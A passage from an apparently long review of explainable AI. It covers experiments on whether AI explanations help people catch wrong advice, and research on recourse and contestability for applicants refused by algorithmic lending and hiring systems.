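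*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation helps people decide more accurately than either they or the AI would alone only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations don't let them do that. Suppose a loan officer learns that missed payments lowered an applicant's score by 0.25. She now knows something about the model but can't tell from that number whether the applicant will repay. Mishra and colleagues think their participants caught no more mistakes because the explanations described how the system had reached its verdict and gave people no new evidence about the car.

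This account also makes sense of the most favorable result for explanations in the recent experiments. In another part of their study, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, answered six of them correctly.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Correct overall |
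|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

When people saw the language model's explanation, they followed more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice. Simply agreeing more often could not produce both results. People were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time.

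An LSAT question contains everything a person needs to answer it, so she can check each step of an explanation against the text. Because she can judge the argument on its merits, it matters less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. To check an explanation of one of the picture puzzles, she would have to translate prose back into shapes. In a larger experiment with those puzzles, adding explanations to the AI's answer again did not improve accuracy.

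The effort of checking probably doesn't fully explain the results, though, because people can also check an expert's explanation against the text, and those explanations helped much less. Each group had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues did not measure whether anybody checked. Even in the best group, people missed more than half of the questions that the AI got wrong.

### Making people think first

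Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such designs "cognitive forcing". A system might hide its advice until the person has made her own decision. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But they required more effort, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject them.

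One of the experiments on New York flats gives this idea some support. When people estimated the prices before they saw the model, those who could read the formula became better at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people were more likely to notice the extra bathrooms before the formula took up some of their attention.

Having people decide before they see the AI's advice isn't always enough. He and colleagues also had everybody do this, and most people who were given explanations still abandoned right answers. This may be because the loan applicants' files contained nothing as conspicuous as a flat with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

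### Learning when the advice is wrong

People also need some way to find out how good the advice is. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no clear difference. The combination tended to do better where people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and worse where the AI was more accurate.

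Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most had given people little chance to learn. A typical experiment took one session with about 30 decisions and no practice, and participants never found out which of their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included groups who got this feedback. Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without it. A positive number means that people and AI together did better than either did alone.

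| | Effect | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

Feedback made no clear difference when people saw no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from outcomes how far to trust the AI. This is plausible, since a doctor who repeatedly finds that a program was wrong when it cited a shadow on an X-ray may start to doubt it whenever it cites one.

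The evidence that explanations with feedback help people decide when to follow advice is still thin. The interval for their effect includes zero, and none of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The numbers also compare people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone, so they don't isolate what the explanation added to the advice.

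The experiment with persuasive explanations comes closer to a direct test, because Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right. Explanations still did not improve accuracy. Each participant made only 20 decisions after six practice ones, which may be too few to learn when a model tends to fail.

Lenders would find it hard to provide such feedback even if it works. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid.

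### Evidence in place of a verdict

If explanations of the model rarely help people check its advice, a system could show them the facts of the case instead. One such proposal, evaluative AI, would give the evidence for and against each option rather than recommend one. A loan officer would see that the applicant missed two payments three years ago and has held the same job for five years, and she would weigh these facts herself instead of being told "refuse, because of missed payments".

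He and colleagues tested part of this idea. One version of their chat asked people which three facts had mattered most to them, then steered them towards explanations of how the AI treated those facts. When people using this version started with the right answer and got wrong advice, they kept their answer only 26% of the time, about the same as with the ordinary chat. This was not a full test, because people still got a verdict from the AI, and the chat gave them information about the model rather than new evidence about the applicant.

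In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants assessed eight claims of the kind that fact-checkers investigate, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could click to open the two documents the AI had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

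| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used it when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Said they had relied on the documents | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Said they had relied on the explanation | 34% | 61% | 59% |

(The group without a real explanation saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and its certainty.)

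Neither kind of explanation measurably changed how often people used the AI's verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Across the experiment, people said they relied on the documents in 67.8% of decisions and on the explanation in 51.8%. This preference for the documents was clear except among people who got an explanation of the uncertainty, who used the two about equally.

In early trials, people focused so much on the documents that they neglected the AI. The researchers then changed the question they asked and added a five-minute limit, so the final experiment may understate how much people prefer evidence.

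The explanations were still useful to some people, who treated them as summaries or compared them with the documents and found errors in the AI's logic. But they also seem to have replaced some reading. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations more and the documents less, so those most at risk of overreliance may also be the least likely to look at the evidence.

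People seem much more likely to look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In earlier experiments, where they had to follow links to other websites, only 10% to 28% did so. In this study, the documents opened in the same window, and all but three participants looked at some of them. This fits the idea that people often skip checking because of the effort involved, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

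Warren and colleagues can't show that the documents improved anyone's decisions, because every group had them. The researchers also removed the names of the sources so that people wouldn't judge a document by its publisher. Participants complained about this and tried to guess the sources from the writing style. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, although they didn't know where the numbers came from.

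## Can a person who was refused use the explanation?

A person who was refused may accept the decision and want to know what to change (recourse), or may think the decision was a mistake and want an explanation that helps them challenge it (contestability).

One sentence was enough for the applicant in the toy example to start on either. The two usually require different information, and an explanation can be true and still not help with either.

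### Good advice that ends in a second refusal

Suppose the applicant wants recourse, and the lender truthfully tells her, "A clean record would have got you approved." She moves to a better-paid job, clears her arrears and pays every bill for two years. But the lender counts a job as stable only after three years. She now has a clean record but no stable job, which scores 0.4, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation applied only if she kept her old job, but nobody told her so.

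Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a model's inputs do not correspond one-to-one to actions a person can take. In their example, a lender that looks at income and length of employment tells a man he needs a higher income. If he changes jobs for better pay, his length of employment resets to zero and the lender may still refuse him. If he waits for a raise, both inputs improve, so he needs a smaller raise than the explanation stated.

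A refused applicant who stays in his job longer to improve his chances could overshoot, because a model might score people with two to four years in their job higher than those with five or more. Even if he is approved, the interest rate might be high, which doesn't help a borrower who would accept only a low one.

In other cases, following the advice would work but would take more than necessary. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance and requires a total of 225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so she is 25,000 short. According to a counterfactual explanation, she would need $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to her balance, and together these would be enough.

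| | Salary | Balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the refusal | $75,000 | $25,000 | 200,000 |
| Counterfactual with a higher salary | $100,000 | $25,000 | 225,000 |
| Counterfactual with a higher balance | $75,000 | $30,000 | 225,000 |
| A $10,000 raise and the savings that follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | 225,000 |

Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, making the changes in a counterfactual explanation is certain to work only if the changed inputs don't affect any others. They would therefore search for the cheapest action rather than the smallest change in the inputs:

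A* = argmin over A of cost(A; x), subject to h(x<sub>A</sub>) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the applicant's data, A is an action such as getting a raise, x<sub>A</sub> is her data once the action has had all its effects, and h is the lender's decision. x<sub>A</sub> is hard to work out because the lender has to know how each input affects the others, such as how salary affects savings. The review *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without a full causal model of this kind. But knowing only which inputs affect which can be enough for advice that works with high probability.

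Counterfactual explanations are easy to produce partly because they describe only the model, so they can be stated without knowing of any causal relationship, as Wachter and colleagues noted. Wachter and colleagues did suggest calculating a change in income together with a change of career, so that the result describes a realistic situation.

Even with a complete causal model, the lender wouldn't know which action suits this applicant. Somebody with a new baby may be able to wait six months for a raise but not to look for another job. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox, because the lender could tailor its advice only by prying into the applicant's life. The lender could instead let her try out changes, but with enough tries she could work out its whole decision model.

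### Changes before she reapplies

Most of these actions take months or years, and the advice may stop working in the meantime. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, show that this can happen even if the lender never changes its model, because inflation and other trends change the applicant's figures while she acts on the advice. In their simulations, the advice failed more often when the trend was stronger. Their remedy takes the trend into account, so it needs a reasonable forecast of it.

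Lenders also retrain their models, and may do so because applicants acted on earlier advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a company that screens applicants for a programming job. Its model has learned that good programmers tend to have a master's degree or to be active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company tells rejected applicants that either would help. Some install a tool that posts to GitHub automatically every day. If many do this, activity on GitHub no longer indicates skill, the retrained model gives it no weight, and the company rejects people who followed its advice.

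A degree is safer advice because studying makes people better programmers, so it will probably still help them under a new model. König and colleagues therefore want institutions to recommend only changes that improve a person's real qualifications. In their experiments, such advice remained valid under a wide range of conditions, while ordinary counterfactual explanations often did not. But real improvement tends to be slow, which leaves more time for the trends that De Toni and colleagues worry about.

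When places are limited, applicants who follow the advice compete with each other. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) trains a program to give recommendations that account for this competition and stay valid for a set period.

A legal remedy would be simpler. As Barocas and colleagues report, Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the applicant makes the changes, the lender would have to approve her, even if its model has since changed. This seems fair because it moves the risk to the lender, who chose the advice. But institutions bound by such promises would probably make them more cautiously, since the company in the GitHub example would have to interview everybody who had installed the tool.

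### How a refusal can be wrong

Now suppose the applicant thinks the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that researchers have neglected her problem mainly because nobody had defined it precisely. They distinguish the decision the lender made from two decisions it should have made:

| Decision | Approve if | What it depends on |
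|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y = 1 | Whether she would in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ | The true probability of repayment for people with her facts |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ | The model's estimate, based on the facts in the lender's file |

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't, x is her true facts, x̃ is what her file contains, and τ is the lender's threshold. Suppose 40% of the people with a certain set of facts would repay, and the lender requires a probability of repayment above 50% (τ = 0.5). Refusing all of them is epistemically correct, because it follows from the facts and the risk the lender has chosen to accept, but it is normatively incorrect for the 40% who would have repaid.

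"Normatively" refers only to the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the aim or the threshold is fair. They reason that most disputes never reach a court, and that a lender is more likely to give way if the applicant shows that the lender has broken its own rules.

They then rank four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for a reversal to the weakest:

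| Level | What has gone wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged whether she would repay | Facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | Her facts did not justify the refusal | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision would be wrong for some case close to hers | A counterfactual explanation or an anchor that conflicts with common sense |
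| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some case close to hers | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |

Only the top two concern her own refusal. The usual explanation methods reach only the bottom two, even when common sense is right.

One of their examples comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. It refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Nobody would expect such a small difference to matter, let alone expect a larger request to succeed where a smaller one failed. If the two requests deserve the same answer, then one of the decisions is wrong. But the applicant can't tell whether the tree was wrong to refuse 1,344 or would be wrong to approve 1,382. (The tree was a poor one. It was right about 68% of the test cases, and approving everybody would have been right about 70%.)

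Their first counterexample shows that the refusal can be the correct decision of the two. Each applicant has a single number between 0 and 1, which equals her true probability of repaying. The approval threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve people whose number is above 0.5. Its model computes a score by doubling numbers below 0.5 and subtracting twice the number from 2 for higher ones, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75.

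| Applicant's number | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that she would have got the loan with a number just over 0.25. She objects that such a small difference shouldn't decide the matter. She is right, but the error she has found is that the lender approves people at 0.26. If the lender corrected it, those people would lose their loans and she would still be refused.

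The applicant at 0.80, by contrast, has a good case. But she too learns that a change of just over 0.05 would have got her the loan, so the size of the change doesn't show which of the two refusals is a mistake.

The counterexample shows that a counterfactual explanation can't prove a refusal wrong, but the explanation may still be a useful clue. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a model's error on a similar case can be a starting point for a challenge, though they consider it a very weak one because most models get some cases wrong.

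### Evidence that would justify a reversal

They name three kinds of evidence that could justify overturning the refusal itself.

One is disagreement between equally good models. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, as described above, and the lender may have ended up with its own partly by chance. Suppose it repeats its training process 100 times with different random choices, and 30 of the models approve the applicant while 70 refuse her. If she deserves approval, 70% of the models are wrong about her. If she deserves refusal, 30% are. So, whatever the right answer is,

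probability that a model chosen this way is wrong about her ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This seems the weakest of the three. The lender can reply that most of its models agree with the refusal, and the applicant has shown only that luck played a part. That is a good reason for someone to look at her application again, but a doubtful reason to approve it automatically.

An error in the data can be enough to overturn a refusal. If the lender's own model would approve the applicant once her file is corrected, the lender can defend the refusal only by casting doubt on its model. But correcting an error doesn't always change the decision. If the toy applicant's missed payments turn out to be a mistake, she gets the loan, but the same correction would not help her neighbour, who has no stable job. People therefore need to see their data and to find out what the model would do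 with the corrected version.

The third kind is a relevant fact that wasn't among the model's inputs. A student accused of cheating can produce her earlier drafts, and a sensible professor will consider them even if the detection software can't use them. Mary Louis's 17 years of paying rent were this kind of evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more facts can't increase the expected number of mistakes, at least if the threshold is 0.5 and the lender makes the best possible use of the facts. In practice, the lender has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a person, who judges how much it matters.

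Under one proposal, lenders would report how far their models disagree about an applicant, show her the data they used, let her test a limited number of changes, and accept further evidence. Its proponents argue that the GDPR may already require this, given the Court of Justice's view that an explanation must enable a challenge. They also acknowledge that it would be expensive and could expose trade secrets.

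### Enough for a review or enough to win

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision contestable if it is wrong by the lender's own standards. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, instead define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review but may not be enough to win it. By that standard, the German applicant who should have asked for 38 more arguably has grounds to contest the refusal.

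Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, using the example of Kenji, a rejected job applicant who would have been hired if he either had one more year of experience or were white. The extra year may be the smaller change, and it is the one he can act on, but only the explanation about race gives him grounds for a complaint. Recourse depends on facts that people can change, while discrimination mostly concerns facts that they can't, so a single counterfactual explanation will rarely serve both purposes.

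It is also hard to rule out discrimination this way. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept her if both were. With ten such characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check, even if each characteristic has only one alternative.

Another of their cases suggests how the two papers fit together. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would have been different if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his diagnosis is an omitted fact that may override the model's prediction. The explanation alone couldn't overturn the prediction, but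 without it he might never have thought to mention the diagnosis.

Huang and Grote agree that counterfactual explanations are a poor tool for finding errors in the data. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual explanation would expose the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio, so it would be easier to show her the file.

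An explanation can include the data, though. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, master's student Kerry Thornhill summarises a comment filed in October 2026 on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions. An applicant who hears that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she hears that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement, or how the employer applied it.

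Both papers would let people query the model themselves a limited number of times, so that the institution no longer picks the explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) suggests a limit of 50 queries and gives the invented example of Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant. Hiring software scores her 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, runs the software again and scores 0.71. Under the proposal, the employer would then have to justify the difference.

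Maria already suspected that her age was the problem. Huang and Grote worry that people without such a suspicion would waste their queries, and they suggest providing case workers to help. This is much the same as the expert help Vredenburgh proposed. But counterfactual explanations were attractive because they were cheap and needed no expert, so relying on case workers removes much of their appeal.

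### What people do with an explanation

Studies of decision subjects have mostly asked how fair a decision seems. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote short stories in which a computer turns somebody down, for instance for a loan or a promotion. They explained the decisions in four ways:

- a list of the inputs and how much each counted
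- the changes that would have altered the result
- a similar case from the past
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or income

In an online experiment, 325 people each saw a dozen cases, either with one style of explanation throughout or with none. The style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. But when another 65 people compared all four styles for the same refusal, they thought it least fair when the explanation cited a similar past case, particularly compared with one that listed changes that would have reversed the decision. In one example of a similar past case, an insurer denies Sarah its cheapest price because Claire, a similar customer, later had an accident. A refused applicant normally gets a single letter, so the larger experiment is probably the better guide, although somebody who applies to several lenders may well compare their explanations.

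Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while they read the cases. Some were more willing to accept a refusal if the person could have done something differently, and one praised a lender for offering alternatives to a man it rejected. Helpful advice may therefore make a mistaken refusal feel deserved. Barocas and colleagues similarly warn that explanations focused on what people can change may hide that a decision depended largely on race. Binns and colleagues didn't test whether anyone would challenge a decision. The refusals were fictional, and participants had no way to appeal.

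Stewart's survey of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025 addresses the question more directly. It counts settlements of at least $50,000 and findings by regulators among the wins.

| Evidence about the system that the challengers obtained | Won | Lost | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

(The six losses with full evidence were all claims against online platforms, which an American law protects from liability.)

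The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among challengers who had evidence, 34 of the 36 who received a detailed explanation won, and so did 33 of the 35 who received none. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

These figures can't show that evidence wins cases. People with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence, and lawyers turn down clients who have none. Stewart did all the coding alone, and counted challengers as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a well-founded case was more likely to be put in that category. The sample also includes government agencies and well-funded organisations, which had evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases and are in a very different position from a refused applicant writing to her bank. Stewart describes the findings as diagnostic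 rather than causal.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether people who get an explanation appeal more often, or succeed more often when they do. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (September 2026), a survey experiment, examines how much job seekers value a right to appeal, but people may not use a right they value. A lender could find out by randomly varying its refusal letters and counting the appeals, but it has little reason to want more appeals.
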